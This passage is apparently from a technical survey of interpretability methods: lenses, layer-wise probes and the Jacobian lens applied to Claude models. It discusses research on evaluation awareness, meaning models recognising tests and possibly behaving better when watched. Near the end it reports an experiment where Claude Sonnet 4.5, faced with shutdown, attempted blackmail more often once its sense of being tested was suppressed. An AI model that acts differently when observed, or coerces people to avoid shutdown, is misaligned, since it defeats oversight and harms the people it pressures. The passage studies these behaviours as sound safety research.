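How much English appears to be present also depends on the readout method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same vectors in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a method that fits a cloud of vectors for each language at each layer, then calculates which cloud a new vector most likely belongs to. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English far more probability than the other two methods. Between half and three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1's layers, the logit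 lens still gave English substantial probability, while the cloud method already favoured the language of the question.

I don't think this means the logit lens is wrong. The tuned lens is trained to match the output, and the clouds are built from text in each language, so both are biased towards the language of the text. The cloud method also has a version of the nearest-token problem, because it has to divide its probability among the candidate languages and has no option for "none". Bayazit and colleagues made no interventions, and they say that without a known right answer they can't tell which method best reflects the computation.

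### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, intervened on Llama 2 7B using two prompts, one asking for "book" to be translated from German into Italian and the other for "lemon" from French into Chinese. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vector at the last position of the second prompt with the corresponding vector from the first. When they did this at layers up to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about layer 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers it answered "book" in Italian. The output language therefore enters the last position before the concept does, and the model can combine one prompt's language with the other's concept.

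This alone doesn't show that the concept is language-neutral, since the model might have a separate "book" for every input language. To test that possibility, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in which the word appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then replaced the vector for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt with the average. If the five vectors were specific to their languages, the model should have had more trouble translating the average. Instead, it gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when the vector came from a single language pair. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain. Five other models, including the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B, also translated the average better than a vector from a single pair.

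The experiment is good evidence against a separate concept for each input language. It is weaker evidence against an English pivot. A model that turned all five words into an internal English "book" would also pass the test, because averaging five identical vectors gives the same vector.

A model trained without English avoids this problem. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a small 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They broke its feed-forward computations into features, each active on only some texts, and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages. The features were most multilingual around layers 5 and 6 and more language-specific near both ends, as in models trained with English. Middle layers can therefore share features across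 languages without English in the training data, at least in a model of this size. A small group of features in the final layers encoded the output language, and Harrasse and colleagues could suppress one language and substitute another by intervening on these features.

### Steering with English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the strongest case that multilingual models process other languages through English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the only one of the four with Mandarin among its listed training languages. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama and Aya, words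 such as prepositions and articles seldom did. This suggests that these two models don't compose a whole English sentence and then translate it, because English should then appear for those words too.

Schut and colleagues added a topic's direction to the model's vectors to make it write about that topic. A direction computed from English sentences generally worked better than one computed from sentences in the language the model was writing. They conclude that the models choose these words in English, because directions from every language should work equally well in a universal space. But a model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences more accurately, in which case English gives a less noisy estimate of a direction that isn't specific to any language.

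Wu and colleagues found a smaller difference when they steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative sentiment. They added the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad" while the model continued Spanish or Chinese texts, and this worked about as well as using the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. The two studies disagree on whether English has an advantage. In both, however, directions taken from English changed what the model wrote in another language, so the later layers must use something that the languages share.

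*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the most direct test, in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The Jacobian lens, which reads a layer by its average effect on later output, showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the correct answer, 大. When the researchers swapped the components along "big" and "bigger" for those along "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long"), so the English-labelled directions evidently influenced the Chinese answer.

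Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, finds the multilingual results only mildly interesting and suspects they could be spurious. One reason is that English tokens may have slightly longer vectors. Their scores would then vary more, so they would be more likely to appear in a list of the few highest-scoring tokens. The other reason is that "big" and 大 probably have similar vectors, which differ mainly by a component for the language. On balance, Nanda still thinks the model represents things in English by default, and expects Chinese models to use a mixture of Chinese and English.

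The second reason matters for the swap. Suppose that each word's vector is the sum of a concept and a language:

big = c_big + e, long = c_long + e, 大 = c_big + z, 长 = c_long + z

Replacing "big" with "long" moves the state along the difference between their vectors, which is c_long − c_big because the English component, e, cancels out. The difference between 长 and 大 is the same because the Chinese component, z, also cancels out. A swap labelled in English should therefore change a Chinese answer even if the model never represents the English word.

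Together, the interventions support the view that models represent concepts in a form shared across languages, which later layers use and put into a particular language near the end. They don't show that the model has to form English words first. Schut and colleagues' steering results suggest that the shared representation is biased towards English in models trained mostly on English, which is close to what Wendler and colleagues proposed. Repeating the swap in Claude with the directions for 大 and 长, at the same middle layers, would better test whether the model is working with English words there. If it is, the Chinese directions should have much less effect than the English ones.

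## Probes for evaluation awareness in eleven open models

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters to safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave better there than it does with real users. A vocabulary readout can't easily detect this recognition, because no single token means "this prompt is a test", and researchers usually look for it with probes. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied such probes to 11 models and reported that the best layer for reading evaluation awareness moves from late to early as model size increases.

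### How to make a layer-wise probe

The researcher starts with two groups of prompts, some that announce a test and some that read like ordinary use (deployment). The model processes each prompt, and the researcher saves the vector at one layer and one position. The simplest probe is the difference between the two groups' average vectors:

w_l = mean(h_l, evaluation prompts) − mean(h_l, deployment prompts)

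A new prompt's score is the dot product of its vector with w_l. For example, if the averages are (3, 1) for evaluation and (1, 2) for deployment, then w_l = (2, −1). A new prompt with the vector (3, 2) scores 4 and one with (1, 1) scores 1, so the probe ranks the first as more like an evaluation.

Logistic regression is the common alternative. It looks for the weights w and the constant b that make the given labels most probable under

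p(evaluation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h_l + b)))

A trained probe can find a separation that the averages miss. But with thousands of weights and a few hundred prompts, it can also fit chance patterns in the training set, so the test has to use prompts that were not used to choose the direction. Prompts from a different source are better still, because two halves of one collection share the same quirks. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy or AUC against depth, and many papers report its highest point.

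### The eleven models

Manek computed a difference of means from 203 synthetic pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contain the same question, followed by an answer letter that labels one prompt as evaluation and the other as deployment. Manek took the vectors at the position of that letter, just before each layer's attention block.

The test set was 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half evaluation and half deployment. For each test prompt, Manek averaged the scores over all tokens except the start marker. Because the direction comes from a single token position but the scores are averaged over many, a high score doesn't reliably mean "evaluation", and the AUC measures only how well the scores separate the two groups. Manek also asked each model directly whether the prompt was evaluation or deployment. In the table, a relative depth of 1 is the last layer.

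| Model | Peak AUC | Relative depth of peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
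| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

In Qwen, apart from the smallest model, the layer where the probe performs best moves from the last layers to the first few as the models get larger. In Gemma, the peak is late at 2B and 9B but about a third of the way through at 27B. The two Llama models peak in the middle, but they are too close in size to show a trend. The strongest probe result came from Llama 1B, which did no better than chance when asked, though only 60% of its answers were usable.

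The peak AUC does not rise steadily with model size, and in Gemma it falls. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues argued that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. They also found very early peaks, at layer 2 of Qwen-2.5-32B and layer 3 of Gemma-3-27B, and suspected that Qwen's earlier exposure to evaluation datasets might partly explain this.

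Manek therefore tested for memorisation. Given the first 60% of a test question, no model reproduced much of the rest, and the Qwen models did no better than the others. All the models also predicted the test items less well than comparable items from the same dataset. These checks make simple memorisation unlikely, but they don't address the possibility that test prompts just look different.

### A test, or the look of a test?

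The early peaks are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Qwen 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is the first layer. If Manek's layer numbering is as described, the vectors there come from the token lookup table, before any information has moved between positions. In that case, the vector at the answer letter depends only on the letter, and a direction computed from such vectors can't contain information about evaluations. A prompt's average score is then a weighted count of its tokens, regardless of their order. On this reading, the AUC of 0.754 shows only that the two groups of prompts use different tokens.

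Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, separated the same 400 items with an AUC of 0.993 using word counts alone. The evaluation items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests, so the word "choice" suggests an evaluation item and "write" suggests a deployment item.

Noël then randomly swapped the labels within the pairs behind Manek's probes, which gives a direction with no consistent meaning. Noël again took the best of several dozen layers, which gives any direction many chances to score well. In four Qwen models and two prompt formats, the meaningless directions were between 70% and 116% as far from an AUC of 0.5 as the published scores. For Qwen 7B, the published distance was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

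The location of the peak was also unstable. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's layers in the median case and 83% in the worst, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. Noël accepts that the best layer's depth may shift with model size, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that it does.

The results also depend on how the prompts are worded. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of six evaluation notices and six deployment notices, and measured how the score changed with model size across the four Qwen models. With one evaluation notice about a monitored trial, the correlation between score and size was +0.94 when the contrasting prompt described an agent midway through a job, and −0.82 when it described a private chat. Directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for the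 same wording on different items. Chaudhary and colleagues' scaling result still held after a correction for choosing the best layer, the only correction Noël could apply to it.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the format of a prompt from its purpose. Devbunova trained one probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and user requests. A second probe used four groups of prompts, adding conversational test prompts and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

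| Prompts | Usual contrast | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. It still classified user requests as deployment when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the format, so formality wasn't the cue. The four-group probe shows that the vectors contain information beyond format. But its test prompts came from the same collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the collections. The conversational test prompts are opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and a reader would find little in them to suggest that they belong to a test.

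Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to test what models say when asked. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, and the best model reached only 0.622. But their probes kept an AUC above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' own answers below chance. The probes therefore detect something in the vectors that survives rewording, but it is hard to say whether this is recognition of a test, because there is no known right answer to check a probe against, as there is for models that researchers have trained to hide a known label.

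### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe may owe its accuracy to its own training and not to anything the model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose a probe has to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, every distinct word gets a random label, so that "run" might always be number 17. The labels mean nothing, and the only way to get them right is to identify the word and memorise its number. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. For a probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control,

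selectivity = 97 − 90 = 7 points

This probe can memorise an arbitrary label for most words, so it could have reached much of its 97% by storing each word's usual part of speech. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 27 points, and its accuracy is better evidence of what the vectors contain. According to Barez and colleagues, a low selectivity, such as 7 points, means that we can't tell how much grammar the vectors contain.

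Hewitt and Liang's own results were close to these numbers. On ELMo, a language model that is not a transformer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on parts of speech by 0.1 points.

The control can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on memorised words.

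*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) ran similar tests on newer models. Linear probes recovered a word's dictionary form from the early layers with 80% to 100% accuracy, but selectivity was close to zero. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflections such as tense and number. The low selectivity for dictionary forms is partly a result of the method. A word's dictionary form depends almost entirely on which word it is, so the real task and the control task require nearly the same information.

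*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe, because the vectors can contain what the control requires even when its labels are random. Other researchers reject the preference for weak probes. According to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), Pimentel and colleagues argue that the more accurate probe is always better for measuring information, and that researchers should ask how easily the information can be extracted. Voita and Titov measure ease of extraction by the length of the shortest message that would transmit both the probe and the labels.

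Manek's probe has little room to memorise, because it is a plain difference of averages and never sees the test labels. It could still take a shortcut by detecting surface form, and a control has to match the shortcut, so Noël scrambled the labels that define the direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to vectors from a chain of reasoning, where the probe predicts whether patching a vector into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with vectors from early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

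### Information the model doesn't use

A selective probe can still find information that does not affect the model's output. Elazar and colleagues tested for this in BERT by removing a property from the model's representations and checking whether it could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, which is high because the word it had to predict was visible in the text.

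| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase quite easily, but BERT doesn't use this information in the last step of its prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed BERT's predictions.

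Probe accuracy and the harm from removal also varied differently across layers. A probe could recover the part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read the part of speech accurately only towards the final layers. The best layer for a probe is therefore a poor guide to where the model relies on the information.

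An unchanged output is weaker evidence than it looks. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers may rebuild the removed information from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The removed directions may also contain other properties correlated with the target, and the model may already have used the information in an earlier layer.

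Steering is the best answer to the objection that probes for evaluation awareness may detect information the model doesn't use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either "an AI evaluator" or "a real user". At the best layer of each of the six models they tested, this direction separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7. In four of the models, they also shifted the internal vectors along this direction while the model wrote. A judge model rated how much awareness of a test each response showed, and the average rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Nayan and colleagues also changed results on three tasks by steering, while random directions had no such effect.

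So later layers can respond to these directions, but this doesn't show that they normally do. Without steering, at least 93.9% of responses in every model scored 0, and the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was always below 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction correlated more strongly with the judge's score than the probe's score did. Since Heidari and colleagues' direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, adding it may also make the model more likely to write about evaluators, whether or not it has recognised a test.

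### The way vectors are taken

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) show how much a curve can depend on choices made before fitting a probe. They probed 10 models for 58 properties of English words, such as frequency, concreteness, emotional tone and the age at which people learn a word. Five models were encoders such as BERT, which read text in both directions, and five were decoders such as Qwen3-32B, which predict the next token. They took each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 sentences from the web. They then fitted linear probes and subtracted the result for shuffled values.

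Words in isolation gave sharper curves with later peaks. With context, the curves were much flatter, staying at 80% to 90% of their maximum through large parts of the network, and selectivity rose for every property. A researcher who tested only isolated words might conclude that the models represent meaning in a narrow band of late layers, even though tests with sentences suggest that it is available almost throughout the network.

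Two results held more generally. The final layer was never the most selective for any property in any model. And frequency tended to be most accessible earlier than concreteness or emotional tone. To compare depths, Tikhomirova and Wulff used a centre of mass, which uses the whole curve:

centre = Σ (l/L) Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

Here l/L is a layer's relative depth, and Δ_l is its selectivity minus that of the worst layer. A small bump in a flat curve can move the peak a long way but hardly moves the centre.

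Other studies show the same sensitivity. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, ordered 16 kinds of task by the depth at which probes could identify them. The order from raw vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the original order, which used standardised vectors, and the order from vectors scaled to the same length had a correlation of 0.101. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late layers. Some curves have no meaningful peak. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), probe accuracy in Gemma 2 2B rises to about 0.82 by the fifth layer and stays high until it declines slightly in the last three.

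A peak in a probe curve shows at which layer the labels were easiest to separate, given these prompts, these vectors and this kind of probe. The model may have computed the property earlier in a form that the probe couldn't read, and it may use it elsewhere or not at all. The workshop listing of *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* describes the finding as a change in where evaluation awareness "is represented". The other version of the abstract has "most linearly recoverable", which is the most a probe can support. Even this weaker claim requires the peak to stay at the same layer when the test items and the wording change, and Noël's results suggest that Manek's peaks don't. The eleven-model study shows that the vectors differ between evaluation and deployment prompts, but not at what depth the models recognize a test.

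## The Jacobian lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, derived from the layer's average effect on what comes later. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

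### From derivatives to words

Suppose a researcher makes a very small change to the vector at layer l and position t. The remaining layers carry the change to the final vector at the same position and, through attention, to the final vectors at later positions. As long as the change is small, doubling it doubles the effect, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, can describe it. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the final vector changes with the j-th number in the layer's vector. The J-lens uses an average of these matrices:

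J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

E stands for an average over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text with 128 tokens each. The reading is then

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

Computing the J-lens takes one backward pass through the model per prompt for every number in the vector. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, 1,000 prompts would take about four million passes. But the lens only has to be computed once per model, and in Anthropic's tests ten prompts were enough for it to outperform the logit lens and the tuned lens. After that, each reading takes one more matrix multiplication than with the logit lens.

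If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The logit lens therefore assumes that a small change at layer l reaches the final layer unaltered. This is nearly true in the last few layers, where the two lenses agree closely. In the earlier example of drift, where later layers swap the axes for "cat" and "dog", the Jacobian is the swap matrix, so the J-lens would correctly return "cat". But the J-lens can't correct a fixed bias, like the one the tuned lens removed in GPT-Neo, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

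Averaging over prompts matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the words that a direction generally makes the model more likely to say with the direction's effects specific to that prompt. In a made-up example, a small step along a direction raises the score of "8" by 2 in a prompt about the legs of spiders, and raises the score of "spider" by 0.1 in each of 999 other prompts. Judging from the first prompt alone, the direction would seem to mean "8". Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the increase is 0.002 for "8" and about 0.1 for "spider".

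The J-lens also benefits from including later positions, since versions that considered only a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. Neel Nanda reviewed the method in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses. He gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where models retrieve "basketball" as soon as they reach "Jordan", even though it is unlikely to be the next word. The word may well come up later in the text, and a lens that includes later positions can pick up that effect.

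### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

In Claude, the tuned lens skips intermediate steps, as Barez and colleagues warned it might. On a question that Claude answers with "red" after identifying Mars, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Anthropic's researchers number layers by percentage depth, from 0 to 100.) The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it shows only fragments such as "vah".

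Nanda explains the difference by comparing regression with derivatives. Regression estimates what the final layer usually contains when an earlier layer contains Mars, including everything the layers in between compute from it. A derivative measures what the model would be more likely to output if the earlier layer contained very slightly more of Mars, a change too small to trigger those later computations.

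A function of one variable shows how far apart the two can be. Let x be 1 if a layer has identified Mars and 0 if it hasn't, and let z be the score that later layers give "red":

z = 5 · sigmoid(20(x − 0.5)), with sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

At x = 0, z is 0.0002, and at x = 1 it is 4.9998. A straight line through these two points has a slope of almost exactly 5, so a lens fitted by regression would turn "Mars" into a strong reading of "red". The derivative is

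dz/dx = 100 · s(1 − s)

where s is the value of the sigmoid. At either point, s(1 − s) is about 0.000045, so the derivative is only about 0.005. A lens based on derivatives would show almost no "red" here, which is correct, because the layer contains Mars and the later layers supply the colour. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence and not the squared error of ordinary regression, but it has the same incentive to predict the result of the later steps.

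In this example, changing x from 1 to 0 lowers the score of "red" by 5, about a thousand times as much as the derivative at x = 1 predicts. A low J-lens score for a word therefore doesn't mean that the layer has little influence on whether the model outputs it. At x = 0.5 the derivative is 25, so the average derivative depends on how often x is near 0.5.

Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the text nor the answer. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and word associations, and larger for the other four, which included arithmetic and rhyme. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

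They also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of the constant it adds, which is the same for every text. This is another reason to be careful with the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers, although their study used other models.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Each token's J-lens vector is its row in the matrix W_U J_l. Apart from the normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this row with the layer's vector. A researcher can also intervene on a layer by adding one of these rows, removing it or exchanging it for another.

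To swap a source token s for a target token t, one puts their J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and works out how much of each the layer's vector h contains. These two amounts are the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, the matrix that finds the best-fitting amounts. One then exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

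For example, let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" (1, 1, 0) and the layer's vector (5, 1, 2). The first two numbers of the layer's vector equal four times "spider" plus one times "ant", so c = (4, 1). Exchanging the amounts gives one times "spider" plus four times "ant", and the layer's vector becomes (5, 4, 2). Plain dot products would have been misleading because the vectors for "spider" and "ant" overlap. They are 5 for "spider" and 6 for "ant".

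Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They then repeated this with 50 two-step factual questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

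The swap might work only because the vector for "spider" already contains some "8" and the vector for "ant" some "6", so that exchanging the animals also exchanges the answers. The researchers tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer over different ranges of layers. If swapping the concept worked only by swapping the answer contained in it, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier. Nanda considers a related explanation, in which the model adds a general "Frenchness" to a "capital city" direction and gets "Paris" without identifying France as a separate step, but finds this unlikely in Claude because swapping the country is considerably more effective than swapping the answer in the layers between the two steps.

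The order of steps is clearer in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranks 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. When Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a rhyming couplet, the J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

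The model can also use a single vector for several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did so at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap, so the model may represent those concepts in a form that single-token vectors don't match.

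### The J-space and verbal report

A vocabulary has more tokens than a vector has numbers, so adding up enough J-lens vectors can produce almost any vector. Anthropic's researchers therefore limit each sum to a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with only positive weights. The J-space is the set of all such sums. An algorithm searches for the sum closest to a given vector. This sum is the vector's J-space component, and subtracting it from the vector leaves the remainder.

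At any layer, the J-space component of Sonnet 4.5's vectors accounts for at most 10% of their variance beyond what random directions would explain. A count of the J-lens vectors active above chance in the middle layers gives 25, but this overstates how many ideas those layers hold. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 words were present after the first few, including those it hadn't reached yet. Many active tokens may therefore stand for one category, a redundancy that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also note in their commentary.

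The J-space component of a concept's vector is small, but it has a large effect on what Claude reports. To measure this, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They computed a vector for each concept from the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space component made up a median of 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance. They then swapped concepts using either this component or the rest of the vector. In a second experiment, they did the same for the intermediate concepts in 90 two-step questions, where the component made up roughly 10% to 15% of the variance.

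| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder acts mostly through the J-space. Later layers can recover the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space, unless the J-space is held at its normal values.

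The contrast between 6% and 59% shows that a push of a given size works much better along the J-space component than along the remainder, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size for the naming test. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, and the remainder has nearly all of it, so the scaling enlarged the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder.

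The naming test also favours the J-lens, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make a model say particular words. The two-step questions are more informative because the model has to use "China" to work out something else. On these questions, the J-space component still does better than the remainder, though by a smaller margin.

### Tasks that don't depend on the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations*, Sonnet 4.5 reads a Spanish passage and then answers a question or continues the text. The researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" across the question. The model then says the language is French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, names Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when continuing the passage, it writes fluent Spanish with or without the swap. It also still notices a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The J-lens shows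 "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so we can't tell from its presence alone whether the model is using it.

When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them at about the right place, but no numbers appear in the J-lens. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties has no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers ask for the length of the line, numbers do appear, and the same change turns the answer from 46 into 65. The model evidently has the count in both cases but puts it into the J-space only when it needs to report it or calculate with it.

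A broader experiment removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage hardly changed. Translations, summaries and sonnets got much worse. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced the intermediate results it would otherwise have had to keep in its vectors.

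The researchers call the unaffected tasks "automatic". They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. They cannot predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space. This is a problem for safety because a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might also run without it.

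### Unspoken signs of recognising a test

Researchers can also use the J-lens to look for evaluation awareness without fitting a probe. Anthropic's researchers placed Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional", before the model had written anything.

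The researchers then removed the J-lens directions of about 30 tokens of the second kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

Nanda has a "boring hypothesis" for the rise in blackmail. The intervention may only stop the model from writing words such as "test", and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test will go on as if it weren't. Nanda still expects some real effect beyond this. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by leaving the J-lens directions intact and forbidding the same words in the output. If blackmail rose as much as it did under the intervention, the change in wording would be enough to explain the result.

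Nanda regards the J-lens as more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects many false positives. In one audit, Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results without explanation, and the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model processed the results. These words suggested that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an idea that Nanda says wouldn't otherwise have come to mind.

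### Concepts without a token

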